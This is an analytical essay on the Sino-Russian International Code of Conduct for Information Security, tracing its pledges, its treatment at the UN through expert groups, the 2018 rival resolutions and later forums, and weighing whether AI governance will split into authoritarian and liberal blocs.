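# The Sino-Russian Code of Conduct for Information Security as a precedent for divided AI governance

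## What the code proposed and what "information security" means in it

The International Code of Conduct for Information Security is a short list of pledges about how states should behave online. China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan sent the first version to the United Nations in September 2011. Those four, joined by Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, sent a revised version in January 2015. The General Assembly, the UN body in which every member state has a vote, has adopted neither. The dispute over the code continued anyway, and some writers on artificial intelligence now see it as a preview of AI governance, which they expect to divide into an authoritarian and a liberal bloc, as they believe cyber governance already has. Whether the comparison holds depends partly on what the sponsors wanted, and therefore on what they meant by "information security".

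### Two ideas of security

In Western usage, cybersecurity means protecting networks, devices and data. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, defines it as the tools, policies and practices that can protect "the cyber environment and organization and user's assets" (quoted in Maurer 2011, *Cyber norm emergence at the United Nations*). The term does not cover what people write and read on the networks. Russia, China and their partners use "information security" to mean protecting the networks and also protecting society and the state from content that a government considers harmful.

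Malware planted from abroad that shuts down a power grid is a threat under both cybersecurity and information security. Posts on a foreign news site that bring crowds into the streets are not a cybersecurity incident, because no machine has failed and nobody has stolen any data, but they can be a threat under information security. Segal made the same contrast in *China and Information vs. Cyber Security* in the week the first version of the code appeared. He wrote that US officials were thinking mainly of critical networks, while the sponsors also had in mind Twitter and the Arab Spring, the uprisings then under way across the Middle East.

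The 2011 text, reproduced in full in the United Nations' *Letter dated 12 September 2011 from the Permanent Representatives of China* (2011), also uses the Western term "cybersecurity". In the preamble, the sponsors endorse a "robust global culture of cybersecurity" and cybersecurity training for poorer countries. They took that language from an earlier General Assembly resolution, 64/211, which a Russian collection of documents, *Международная информационная безопасность* ("International Information Security"), lists under American initiatives. So the sponsors accepted the Western term and what it covers, but wanted "information security" to cover more.

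### From Moscow to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation

Russia brought the wider idea to the UN in September 1998, when its foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, sent the Secretary-General a draft resolution on information technology and international security. The General Assembly adopted it without a vote that December as resolution 53/70, which invited governments to submit their views on definitions and possible "international principles". Maurer describes suspicion on both sides from the start. The United States and European governments thought a treaty along these lines could become a cover for limiting the freedom of information, while Russian officials feared a cyber arms race against the country that led the field.

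Russia submitted its own answer in 1999, a set of principles and a list of threats. McKune (2015), in *An Analysis of the International Code of Conduct for Information Security*, quotes several phrases from it, including "domination or control in the information area" and "unauthorized transboundary influence through information". The second phrase fits the foreign news posts fairly well. McKune, writing for the Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group on digital rights, connects the Russian approach with the generals of FAPSI, Russia's electronic intelligence agency. One of them, Vladislav Sherstyuk, ran the agency in 1998, moved to the Russian Security Council the next year, and was responsible for drafting the information security doctrine that the president approved in 2000.

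These principles made no progress at the UN in 1999 but had much more success in the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), the security body that China, Russia and four Central Asian states founded in 2001. The SCO first focused on what its members call the "Three Evils" of terrorism, separatism and extremism. It added information security to its agenda with an action plan in 2007, and in June 2009 the members concluded an Agreement on Cooperation in the Field of International Information Security, which sets out the main threats and defines the key terms. McKune finds the Russian ideas of 1999 "clearly integrated" in it. In June 2011 the members announced that they would seek something similar for the whole world, and the letter to the UN followed in September.

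In May 2011 the Obama administration had published a strategy calling for international agreement on norms (stated expectations of how states should behave, whether or not they are legally binding), but it had not put a set of norms before the UN for other states to adopt. Meyer (2015), in *Seizing the Diplomatic Initiative to Control Cyber Conflict*, thinks that China and Russia saw this opening and took it "adroitly". Meyer, a former Canadian ambassador for disarmament, also admires the form they chose. Both countries usually prefer treaties, but this time they drafted a General Assembly resolution, with adherence "voluntary and open to all States". This suited American governments that did not want to take agreements to the Senate. China and Russia had hardly given up on a treaty, though. Maurer notes that Russia published a concept for a convention on the same subject a week later.

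### The eleven pledges of 2011

A state that joined would have made eleven pledges, lettered (a) to (k). Pledge (a) is to comply with the UN Charter and to respect sovereignty, human rights and the diversity of countries' histories, cultures and social systems. Most of this is standard UN language, but the mention of social systems is more pointed, and McKune relates it to Chinese resistance to "universal values" as a Western idea.

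Under (b), states would not use the technology for hostile activities or aggression, and would not "proliferate information weapons or related technologies". This is the arms control part of the code, and nobody could have applied it as written, because the text does not define an information weapon. Meyer wonders whether proliferation would include selling subscriptions to a magazine critical of some government, or selling laptops, since people launch attacks from them. "Hostile activities" is no clearer, and a government might apply the phrase to a server that hosts an opposition website.

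Critics quoted pledge (c) more than any other. It begins with cooperation against crime and terrorism and goes on to "curbing the dissemination of information that incites terrorism, secessionism or extremism". It then extends to information that "undermines other countries' political, economic and social stability" and their "spiritual and cultural environment". Most governments would agree to act against incitement to terrorism, but some ministry could see almost any serious political journalism as disturbing a country's stability or spiritual environment. Because the pledge covers harm to other countries, a government that joined would have promised to help its partners against material that its own law might protect.

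Under pledge (d), states would try to keep supply chains secure, so that other states could not use their "core technologies and other advantages" to undermine a country's "independent control" of its information technology. Segal counted cooperation on supply chains among the better parts of the code. He also noted that the rest of the pledge fitted poorly with American policy, since the State Department was then supporting tools for getting around the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign sites. Pledge (e) reaffirms each state's right to protect its "information space" from threats and disturbance. Meyer remarks that here again, states might disagree about whether something is a disturbance or free expression.

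Pledge (f) is the only one devoted to individual rights. Under it, states would fully respect the freedom to search for, acquire and spread information, "on the premise of complying with relevant national laws and regulations". Because of this condition, a government could ban a newspaper under national law without breaking the pledge.

In pledge (g), the sponsors proposed a "multilateral, transparent and democratic international Internet management system". The key term is "multilateral", which means that governments make the rules among themselves. Under the multistakeholder model, they share the work with companies, engineers and civil society. The internet had broadly developed that way, and the United States and its allies wanted to keep it so. Pledge (h) is consistent with the multilateral approach, since it calls for states to "lead all elements of society" in understanding their responsibilities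 for information security.

The last three are milder: help for developing countries (i), more international cooperation and a larger role for the UN in making norms (j), and peaceful settlement of disputes without the threat or use of force (k). Segal reads even (k) as aimed at the American strategy of May 2011, which had reserved the right to answer a cyberattack by "all necessary means", including military ones.

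### What changed in 2015

Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan had already co-sponsored the first version, according to Digital Watch's *International code of conduct for information security (updated proposal)* (2015), so the six signatures of 2015 formalised existing support. Xinhua's *SCO member countries propose updated cyber security draft rules to UN* (2015) attributed the new draft to the whole SCO, which then had six members. The originals of the revised code are in Chinese and Russian. The official Chinese text is the United Nations' *2015年1月9日中国、哈萨克斯坦、吉尔吉斯斯坦、俄罗斯联邦、塔吉克斯坦和乌兹别克斯坦常驻联合国代表给秘书长的信* (2015), the six ambassadors' letter of 9 January.

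| Subject | 2011 version | 2015 version |
|---|---|---|
| Arms | (b) No hostile acts; no proliferation of "information weapons" | (2) No activities contrary to international peace and security; no mention of weapons |
| Other countries' stability | (c) Help to curb information that undermines it | (3) Do not use networks to interfere in other states' affairs or undermine their stability |
| Content | (c) Terrorism, secessionism, extremism, and anything that undermines stability or the "spiritual and cultural environment" | (4) Terrorism, separatism, extremism, and incitement to ethnic, racial or religious hostility |
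| Expression | (f) Free within national law | (7) Free within the limits that international human rights law permits |
| Running the internet | (g) Multilateral management | (8) Multilateral management, with an equal role for every government |
| Companies and civil society | (h) States lead them | (9) States cooperate fully with them |
| Building confidence | No separate pledge | (10) Voluntary exchange of strategies and good practice |

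The revised code no longer mentions "information weapons" or the "spiritual and cultural environment". It replaces the weapons ban with only a general promise to avoid anything that would, in the English version Meyer quotes, "run counter to the task" of keeping international peace and security.

The content clause changed more than most commentators of the time acknowledged. Meyer, for example, wrote that the sponsors had kept the "information control functions" tied to stability. In 2011 a state would have pledged to help suppress information that unsettled its partners, whoever published it. The 2015 version still mentions stability, but in clause 3, where a state pledges not to use networks *itself* to interfere in others' affairs or upset their stability. In the earlier example of the foreign news posts, the 2011 wording would commit the government of the country where the site is based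 to helping its partners curb them. Under the 2015 wording, that commitment would apply only if the posts promoted terrorism, separatism or extremism or stirred up hostility between ethnic, racial or religious groups. If the government itself had paid for the posts, clause 3 would probably apply.

This may not protect journalists much, because governments can interpret separatism and extremism, two of the SCO's Three Evils, very broadly. Clause 6 also preserves each state's right to defend its information space at home. The revision narrowed what governments would do for one another but left them nearly as free as before to censor their own citizens.

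The sponsors also added references to the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a small UN group that reports by consensus and had reached agreement on cyberspace in 2013. They expanded the offer to poorer countries as well. The Chinese text of clause 11 includes money in addition to technical help.

### The objections

McKune's criticism is mainly about clause 7. The clause now refers to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty on such freedoms, instead of national law. Article 19(3) of the covenant permits limits on expression only where the law provides for them and where they are necessary, either to respect the rights or reputations of others or to protect national security, public order, public health or morals. The sponsors copied both the necessity test and the list of grounds. On paper this is an improvement, because a government could no longer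 satisfy the pledge just by pointing to a statute.

McKune objects that the sponsors quoted the exceptions at length and said little about the right. The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the covenant, has warned that states must not reverse "the relation between right and restriction", and that restrictions must be proportionate. McKune doubts that censorship in the SCO states comes close to that standard, and suspects that the clause was meant to make this censorship look lawful. The code has no body to decide whether restrictions meet the standard, so each state would judge its own. The clause also differs slightly between languages. The English version that McKune quotes protects online the rights people have offline, while the Chinese version has "rights and obligations".

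Neither version mentions privacy. McKune traces the line about online and offline rights to a 2013 General Assembly resolution on privacy in the digital age, where the sentence continues "including the right to privacy". The sponsors dropped that phrase. She takes this as unwillingness to deal with state surveillance, and a more charitable explanation is hard to find.

American officials had a different objection to the 2011 code, which they read as denying that existing international law, including the law on the use of force, already applied in cyberspace. Just Security's *International Cyber Governance* (2015) found the revision no better, and possibly worse. China and Russia had accepted in the 2013 GGE report that international law, "in particular the Charter of the United Nations", applies in cyberspace. But in the new preamble the sponsors cited paragraph 16 of that report, on norms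 that states might develop later, and left out paragraph 19, which contains the agreement. *Will China and Russia's Updated Code of Conduct Get More Traction* (Grigsby 2015) also noted this selective quotation.

This objection is weaker than the one about rights. Both versions begin with a pledge to comply with the Charter, and the 2015 preamble speaks of norms "derived from existing international law". Just Security acknowledged that the missing paragraph might be an oversight. The sponsors plainly wanted new rules in addition to the old ones. The United States saw less need for new rules and did not want to give up its freedom to retaliate for a code whose terms it distrusted.

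### The sponsors' case

*China, Russia and Other Countries Submit the Document of International Code* (2011), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, called the code the first fairly comprehensive set of international rules proposed for information security and invited other countries to discuss it. The sponsors reasoned that because states are sovereign equals, none should have more say than another over a network on which they all depend. In 2015 they wrote this into clause 8, under which all states "must play the same role in, and carry equal responsibility for," governing the internet.

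Similar wording had appeared in a resolution attached to the ITU telecommunications treaty that governments revised in Dubai in December 2012. The resolution gave all governments "an equal role and responsibility" for internet governance. The United States, Britain, France and Germany refused to sign the treaty, citing this resolution, and defended the multistakeholder model as more open. Russia, China and many developing countries answered that this model favoured the West, because the large internet companies were American and the United States had much of the influence over ICANN, the body that manages domain names. Andrey Krutskikh, who represented Russia in Dubai, accused the other side of "attempting to preserve their present advantages". Both sides had a point, since a forum open to companies and campaigners does in practice favour the countries that have the most of them, while a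 forum of governments alone shuts out people whose own government does not speak for them. Clause 9, on cooperation with companies and civil society, did little to resolve the disagreement. Grigsby thought it a change of style more than substance, and Just Security pointed out that it is separate from clause 8, which gives a role only to states.

In June 2013, Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, began leaking documents that made complaints about American dominance much easier to believe. One was an October 2012 presidential directive on offensive cyber operations. According to Meyer, it allowed operations that went beyond answering imminent threats, including some, apparently with the president's approval, that could cause "loss of life". The budget of the US military's Cyber Command grew from $114 million in 2010 to $447 million in 2014. A government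 without such forces could find a pledge of restraint attractive even if it did not share Moscow's views on censorship.

But the sponsors were poor advocates of restraint, since they removed the weapons clause themselves. Just Security suggested that they may have accepted the American criticism that the same technology serves civilian and military purposes, or may have wanted to keep their own stockpiles of software flaws. In May 2014 the United States had indicted five Chinese officers for hacking American companies, which China angrily denied. McKune records that Chinese spokespeople repeatedly brought up the code when answering such accusations. The sponsors also used Snowden's disclosures selectively. The disclosures were about surveillance, but the code they supposedly vindicated contains nothing on privacy.

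Krutskikh came close to stating the whole position in a 2013 interview. McKune reports that he compared American dominance of the internet to the early monopoly on the atomic bomb and spoke of the need to keep "harmful" influence from taking hold through the internet. He seems to have seen the two concerns as belonging together. Other governments could agree with the comparison without wanting to police influence. Grigsby supposed that the 2015 revision was aimed at such governments, in developing and middle-income countries that wanted an open internet for economic growth but were nervous about what else came with it.

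## What the United Nations did with the code, 2011 to 2026

China and Russia circulated both versions of the code as attachments to letters and never asked the General Assembly to vote on either. Whatever effect the code had at the UN came through other documents. Accounts of that effect often confuse noting a proposal, adopting it and borrowing from it. A UN body that *notes* a proposal records that it exists, and the General Assembly decided in 2001 that the word implies neither approval nor disapproval. A body that *adopts* a text makes the text its own. Governments can also borrow ideas or phrases from a proposal for another text and adopt that text. UN groups noted the code several times, but no UN body adopted it. It is harder to say how much they borrowed from it, and the best evidence comes from a dispute over two resolutions in 2018.

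### The expert groups

Until 2018 the work took place mainly in Groups of Governmental Experts, which Russia proposed through a regular resolution in the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security. Every member state sits on the First Committee, which votes on draft resolutions before the full Assembly (the plenary) does. Each group of experts had between 15 and 25 members and worked by consensus. Meyer (2018) pointed out that most of these experts were serving foreign ministry officials, who tended to repeat their governments' positions.

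This table's entries up to 2017 come from Tikk's chapter *Cyber arms control and resilience* in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

| Years | Forum | States taking part | Agreed report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–05 | GGE | 15 | No |
| 2009–10 | GGE | 15 | Yes |
| 2012–13 | GGE | 15 | Yes |
| 2014–15 | GGE | 20 | Yes |
| 2016–17 | GGE | 25 | No |
| 2019–21 | GGE | 25 | Yes |
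| 2019–21 | Open-ended working group | Open to all members | Yes |
| 2021–25 | Open-ended working group | Open to all members | Yes |
| From 2026 | Global Mechanism | Open to all members | Permanent forum |

The first group could not even agree that the technology might threaten international peace. According to Tikk, the cyberattacks on Estonia in 2007 and during the Russo-Georgian war of 2008 changed that.

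In paragraph 18 of the 2013 United Nations report, the experts noted the 2011 code and named its sponsors in a single sentence. The next two paragraphs mattered more. Paragraph 19 contains the agreement on international law and the Charter that the sponsors later left out of their revised preamble. In paragraph 20, the experts affirmed that state sovereignty applies in cyberspace, including to a state's jurisdiction over infrastructure on its territory. China and Russia could welcome that, but infrastructure means cables and servers, while the code's "information space" would also include what people publish.

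Two years later, the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) noted the revised code, again in one sentence. In the next paragraph, the experts recommended 11 voluntary norms of their own. Under these norms, states should not damage another country's critical infrastructure, attack its computer emergency response teams or knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts. They should help when another state's infrastructure is under attack, and encourage people to report software flaws responsibly. That December the General Assembly called on all states, by consensus, to be guided by the report, an endorsement the code never received.

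Some of the norms resemble parts of the code. One covers the integrity of supply chains and the proliferation of "malicious ICT tools and techniques" (ICT stands for information and communications technology), which recalls the 2011 pledge on information weapons. But Russia and China were not the only countries worried about supply chains, and Russia's concept of an information weapon covered much more than tools for breaking into computers. Tikk quotes a Russian definition from 1999 that included the "mass manipulation of a State's population". None of the 11 norms calls for governments to suppress content that might unsettle a country. The norm on human rights cites two resolutions on privacy, a subject that the sponsors had kept out of the code.

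### Why the fifth group failed

The 2015 report had avoided the hardest legal question through careful wording. The experts mentioned an "inherent right" of states to take measures recognised in the Charter, which a reader could take to mean self-defence. They listed the law-of-war principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction, with the qualifier "where applicable". The next group, which met in 2016 and 2017, had to clarify how international law applies, and therefore to settle what its predecessor had left vague.

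The group could not agree on a report, and its chair reported that "deep divisions" remained. The United States insisted on a victim's right to self-defence and to countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps taken in response to another state's breach. According to Tikk, China rejected applying the law of war to cyberattacks and suggested that the Charter forbids any use of force in cyberspace. This position reflected a reasonable fear that rules for fighting in cyberspace would make fighting there look normal. Cuba, another member of the group, told the First Committee in 2018 that it rejected "the militarization of cyberspace". The United States answered that a state under attack needs to know what it may lawfully do.

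China and Russia differed slightly on this. Russia included individual and collective defence among the principles on which it wanted to build a new system, and Tikk sees this as a potential dividing line between the code's two main sponsors. Meyer attributes some of the failure to worsening relations among the big cyber powers, which made it harder to compromise on any wording. The General Assembly passed no substantive resolution on the subject in 2017, and the series of expert groups stopped.

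### What Russia put in and took out in 2018

In October 2018 Russia came closest to formally proposing that the UN adopt the code. *Unpacking The Competing Russian and U.S. Cyberspace Resolutions at the United Nations* (Grigsby, 2018) describes a draft resolution that asked the General Assembly to endorse a code of conduct of about 25 paragraphs, which combined norms from the GGE reports with language from the code of 2011 and 2015. Meyer singled out the right of states to protect their "information space" against "threats, interference, attack and sabotage", which governments could use to justify censorship because each would decide for itself what counted as a threat.

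The United States answered with its own draft, backed by the European Union's members, Canada, Australia, Japan and others. It proposed another GGE, whose report would include an annex of the members' national views on international law. Grigsby thought this was partly a way to get China's views on the law of war in writing. Meyer found it ironic that the American draft was closer than the Russian one to the resolutions Russia had sponsored for years.

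Russia then revised its text, removing the title "code of conduct" and the right to protect an information space. Grigsby's *The United Nations Doubles Its Workload on Cyber Norms* describes the change as a removal of the language taken from the code, which probably made the text easier for other governments to accept. Russia also dropped its request for a new GGE and proposed an open-ended working group (OEWG), a negotiating group that any member state can join. Its delegate said that "club agreements" belonged to the past.

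Although the code's wording was gone, the idea behind it remained in the final text, which the UN General Assembly adopted as resolution 73/27. The preamble recalls resolution 36/103, a 1981 declaration against intervention and interference in states' internal affairs. It also reaffirms a "right and duty" to combat "false or distorted news" that could count as interference, and a duty to refrain from "hostile propaganda". Tikk describes the declaration as "long-forgotten" and finds in it several ideas that Russia and China have promoted at the UN, including the right of states to develop their own information and media systems. The declaration had one great advantage over the code because the General Assembly had already adopted it. However, these passages appear only in the preamble and commit nobody to a particular action.

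The main part of the resolution contains 13 rules, credited to the GGE reports of 2013 and 2015. Russia reached that number by splitting one of the 11 norms in two and adding a rule on the private sector and civil society. It also expanded the norm on evidence to include a statement that accusations against states "should be substantiated". The experts had agreed on that statement in 2015, but in their discussion of international law, not in their list of norms. The statement is clearly useful to Russia, which other governments often accuse of hacking. Such changes help explain why the American delegate complained of cherry-picking and why Canada, which had supported earlier Russian resolutions, said that selected excerpts distorted the reports' meaning.

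### The votes

On 8 November 2018 the First Committee approved both drafts, Russia's by 109 votes to 45 with 16 abstentions and the American one by 139 to 11 with 18 abstentions. The UN General Assembly adopted Russia's text in plenary on 5 December, by 119 to 46 with 14 abstentions. It postponed the vote on the American text because of the cost to the UN budget, then adopted it on 22 December, by 138 to 12 with 16 abstentions, as resolution 73/266, *Advancing responsible State behaviour in cyberspace* (2018).

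Both the American and Russian drafts passed, and the American one was more popular, as Grigsby had predicted. He had expected the American approach to prevail, reasoning that the UN prefers small steps and that diplomats would not rally to a long code full of vague and unfamiliar language. By the time of the vote, Russia had removed much of what he thought diplomats would reject. Most governments did not split over the drafts as he had predicted, with the Western allies on one side and China, Russia and a group of partners he called "largely autocratic" on the other.

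The vote totals alone show that many states voted for both the American and Russian texts. Of the UN's 193 members, 139 voted for the American text in committee and 54 did not. The Russian text had 109 supporters, so at least 55 of them also voted for the American text. The same calculation gives a minimum of 64 in the plenary. Both figures are lower limits, because some states supported neither text. A count of the committee votes by country, from the UN General Assembly's *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2018), puts the overlap there at 81.

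| Vote on Russia's text | For the US text | Against it | Abstained | Did not vote | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | 81 | 11 | 11 | 6 | 109 |
| Against | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Abstained | 9 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 16 |
| Did not vote | 4 | 0 | 0 | 19 | 23 |
| Total | 139 | 11 | 18 | 25 | 193 |

Only 56 states supported one text and opposed the other. Of these, 45 backed the American text, nearly all of them European or close allies, and 11 backed the Russian one. (Mozambique said afterwards that it had meant to abstain on the American text, which would reduce the 81 to 80.) Five states, among them Malawi and Samoa, sponsored both drafts. Even the six governments behind the 2015 code split over the American text: China and Russia voted against it, Kazakhstan and Tajikistan voted for it, and Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan did not vote.

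The United Nations' *First Committee Approves 27 Texts* summarises the reasons several governments gave for voting for both resolutions. Indonesia said the matter was urgent, states had benefited from the expert groups, and a group open to everyone could complement them. Singapore considered the two processes compatible and credited both sponsors with amending their drafts. Bangladesh accepted having two resolutions as an exception that should not become a precedent. The Philippines wanted the subject depoliticised and told the United States and Russia to work together.

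States often voted for Russia's text more because they wanted the open forum than because they agreed with the rest of the wording, and they did not have to share Russia's ideas about content to do so. India said it supported the working group but had reservations about some of the language. Japan voted against the text because of how it treated the earlier reports, but also supported an inclusive and open process. Algeria backed Russia's draft and abstained on the American one because it preferred a forum in which all states could take part. Egypt, which voted against the American draft, complained about years of "going around in circles" while some states resisted turning the experts' recommendations into firmer rules.

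The 81 governments that voted for both texts gave up very little by doing so, and some may simply have wanted to offend nobody, so their votes could be overinterpreted. A choice between two treaties with incompatible duties would have been a harder test. Still, the United States and Russia had each asked other governments to reject the rival text, and most of those present declined.

### One forum again

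Grigsby expected little good from having two groups. He warned that only countries with large missions in New York could follow both properly, that others might favor whichever forum was friendlier to them, and that consensus would be far harder among 193 states than among 25. The last warning proved too pessimistic. Each group agreed on a report in 2021, according to *Cyber Stability Conference 2021* (2023) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

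The OEWG finished first, on 12 March. In the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Open-ended Working Group* (2021), states reaffirmed the existing framework of international law and 11 voluntary norms, but did not agree on new legally binding obligations, which the report lists among the ideas that lacked general support. The code appears only in an annexed summary by the Swiss chair, Jürg Lauber, who stated that the summary did not represent a consensus. There, "some States" noted the 2015 proposal, so ten years after the first letter the code had still only been noted, and this time not by the whole group. An earlier UN draft was vaguer, stating that "attention was drawn" to the proposal without indicating how many governments were interested.

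In November 2021 the United States and Russia sponsored a joint resolution, and the First Committee adopted it without a vote. ICT4Peace, a foundation that Meyer advises, observed that the resolution's long title combined the titles of the two rival texts of 2018. The resolution accepted a second OEWG, due to run until 2025, as the place for further talks. This gave Russia the format it had wanted, but the new group started from the norms and legal conclusions of the GGEs, which the United States had defended.

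This truce outlasted Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Kastelic (2026), in *Rules, Norms and Principles*, counts three annual progress reports and a final report, all agreed by consensus, and also discusses proposals on norms that did not win consensus. Agreement on the final report remained uncertain until the end. On 10 July 2025 the chair sent delegations another revised text, which he called his "best attempt" at a balance, and the group reached consensus that month.

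The outcome was a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, which the General Assembly took forward in resolution 80/16. It replaced the series of temporary groups and is open to every government, which is close to the larger UN role that the code's sponsors proposed in 2011. At its first plenary session, on 20–24 July 2026, Russia sought legally binding agreements, as it had in various forms since before the code, but the other members have not promised to accept them.

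### A treaty by another route

Russia did get a treaty on cybercrime. The First Committee's talks concern what states do to one another, and Tikk notes that they do not cover crime, so Russia pursued it separately. Many Western governments already belonged to the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty that the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, and saw no need for a second one.

The early votes were less comfortable for Russia than those on the OEWG. *Breaking Down the Vote on Russia's New Cybercrime Resolution at the UN*, from the Washington think tank New America, examined how "Digital Deciders", its term for countries not firmly attached to either model of the internet, voted on an earlier Russian resolution. Argentina, Mexico, Costa Rica, Uruguay and Paraguay all abstained, though all five had voted for both the Russian and the American texts in the First Committee in 2018.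 New America also cautioned that many governments lack the diplomats to study such proposals closely and tend to vote with their usual groups. If so, a vote may partly reflect habit rather than a considered choice between the two models.

In December 2019 the General Assembly nevertheless set up a committee to negotiate the treaty, by 79 votes to 60 with 33 abstentions. Western states that had opposed the project joined the talks and helped to narrow it. Russia's draft had included offences related to extremism, which would have brought the code's provisions on content into criminal law. The finished treaty deals mainly with offences such as hacking, online fraud and the sexual abuse of children. It also provides for governments to share electronic evidence of other serious crimes. Human rights organisations fear that some governments will use this against journalists and dissidents, because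 a crime's seriousness depends on how severely each country chooses to punish it.

The General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime without a vote in December 2024. By late 2026 it had 96 signatories, including many Western states but not the United States. Only ratification binds a state to the treaty, and three of the signatories have ratified it. It needs 40 ratifications to enter into force. Negotiators will meet in January 2027 to discuss an additional protocol, which could add offences and so gives Russia another chance to propose those that other states refused.

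## The argument that AI governance will divide the same way

The bloc prediction is the claim that AI governance will divide into an authoritarian and a liberal bloc, as cyber governance supposedly has. A bloc, in this sense, is a group of states that votes together and joins the same institutions across many questions, not just on one vote. People who make the prediction tend to state the conclusion and leave out some of the steps, which are roughly these:

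1. Cyber talks divided because states disagreed about what they were trying to secure.
2. States took sides by regime type, autocracies against democracies.
3. The same states bring the same aims to AI.
4. Governments will make AI rules in similar forums and by similar methods.

All four are plausible, but they are not equally strong, and the argument also assumes that cyber governance really did divide.

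### Who makes the argument, and from what

*Governing AI in the global disorder* (2024), an article in The Strategist from an Australian think tank, gives one of the plainest versions of this argument. It reasons that countries are drawn to AI rules that fit their political systems, so the world will probably end up with "different regions and blocs adhering to distinct rules and norms". It draws a parallel with the open internet, which is already under strain, and warns that AI could "turbocharge this fragmentation".

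The legal scholar Anu Bradford, who wrote *Digital Empires*, distinguishes three models of regulation: American, driven by markets; Chinese, driven by the state; and European, driven by rights. In *The Battle for the Soul of the Digital Economy*, a 2023 interview published by Groupe d'études géopolitiques, she reduces the three to two by describing a "horizontal battle" between "techno-democracies" and "techno-autocracies". IGCC's review of the book, *Democracies and Autocracies Compete to Rule the Digital World*, finds this two-way contest more persuasive than her claim that America is losing to both China and Europe.

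In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, Basu (2026) explicitly links AI governance to cyber diplomacy, writing, "The cyber domain offers important insights into China's global governance ambitions." But Basu concludes from the same history that developing countries are unlikely to align wholesale with the Chinese and Russian vision.

These authors base their arguments on the internet or on cyber diplomacy in general. Hardly anyone seems to draw conclusions about AI from the code itself. Those who treat the code as a sign of two camps were writing about the internet. For example, Defense One's *Russia, US Offer Competing Vision of Cyber Norms to the UN* presented the rival drafts of 2018, one of which borrowed from the code, as "a clash between autocracies and democracies".

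*Authority conflicts in internet governance* (Flonk, Jachtenfuchs and Obendiek, 2020) also cites the code and gives the most careful account of the two camps. People in its "liberal sphere" see the internet as an opportunity and favour multistakeholder governance, while those in its "sovereigntist sphere" see it as a threat and favour multilateral governance. The study covers four conflicts, beginning in 2003. Only one, the Dubai telecommunications conference of 2012, left states with two sets of rules, as 89 countries signed the revised treaty and 55 stayed with the 1988 version. The study finds that such conflicts "do not necessarily lead to fragmentation", which is evidence against inferring two systems of governance from the existence of two camps.

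### What the camps disagreed about, and who was in them

The first premise explains the code's reception well but other parts of the cyber dispute less well. At the World Summit on the Information Society, which met in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, governments argued mainly about who should run the internet. Flonk and colleagues found less conflict over content, probably because few people outside the industrialised countries were online yet. Brazil and South Africa joined China in asking for governments to have a larger role in running the internet. The European Commission also proposed a more "multilateral" basis for running it, before European governments settled for a compromise with the United States. Their complaint was about American control of ICANN, which a democracy could object to as easily as an autocracy.

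The 2017 expert group broke down over self-defence and the law of war. Chatham House's *Tackle the 'Splinternet'* attributes the failure to a divide between "two principal techno-ideological blocs", one for openness and one for sovereignty, but a government's views on censorship do not settle its position on self-defence or the law of war. Tikk also points out that Russia and the United States were both reluctant to promise restraint in operations short of force, such as espionage and the destruction of data.

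Flonk and colleagues write that views on content, institutions and law "often come in packages". A defender could answer that it therefore hardly matters which of the three starts a dispute. That seems fair for Russia and the United States, but many other governments accepted only part of a package.

Those governments are the main problem for the second premise. When Russia's cybercrime resolution went to a committee vote in November 2018, every country that New America classed as "global and open" voted against it, and all but two of the "sovereign and controlled" ones voted in favour. But of the 50 Digital Deciders in between, 25 voted for the resolution and seven against. India, Brazil and Nigeria, three of the world's largest democracies, were among the 25. India had refused to sign the Dubai treaty six years earlier, while Brazil, Mexico and South Korea had signed it.

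Flonk and colleagues can accommodate this because they define their spheres by positions on internet governance, not by fixed membership. They put two kinds of government in the sovereigntist sphere: autocracies that want to protect their rule, and developing countries that want more influence relative to Western states and companies. This keeps the two camps but no longer separates them by regime type. The prediction that AI governance will split into the same blocs depends on that separation, because without it nobody can tell in advance which side Brazil or India will take.

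Another possible reply is that the countries in between had not really chosen a side yet. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) described India, Indonesia and South Africa as "swing states" that had been largely "non-committal" in the First Committee and had put little diplomatic effort into the talks. They might still choose once the stakes are higher. That is a reason to expect a contest over them, but it gives little basis for predicting who will win.

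### The code beside the AI texts

The third premise is easier to test because the code's sponsors have written a good deal about AI. President Xi Jinping launched China's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and an English text appears in Akin Gump's *Global AI Governance Initiative*. In July 2025 China added a thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

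SCO leaders issued a declaration on AI at Tianjin that September. It names nine states, including all six sponsors of the 2015 code but not India, the tenth member. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* includes a translation. CADE's *SCO expands cooperation on AI, computing and information security* summarises the further measures the leaders adopted at Bishkek a year later.

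| Subject | The code | China's 2023 Initiative | SCO texts on AI, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Respect for sovereignty; a right to protect one's "information space" | Suppliers of AI should respect other countries' sovereignty and laws | Cooperation should respect sovereignty, and AI should not threaten it |
| Content | 2011: curb information that undermines stability. 2015: no interference through networks; curb extremism and incitement | No use of AI to manipulate opinion, spread disinformation, interfere in other countries or disrupt social order | No clause on content in the 2025 declaration on AI |
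| Supply chains | 2011: no use of "core technologies" to undermine another state's control | No monopolies or coercive measures that disrupt supply | Equal right to develop and use AI; shared computing capacity |
| Developing countries | Technical help; money as well in the 2015 version | Help with AI and with governing it | Training, investment and infrastructure |
| United Nations | A larger role in making norms | Talks at the UN on an institution to govern AI | A "central role" in decisions on AI |
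| Safety of products | No system of testing | Testing according to risk; human control | Safety, reliability and transparency |

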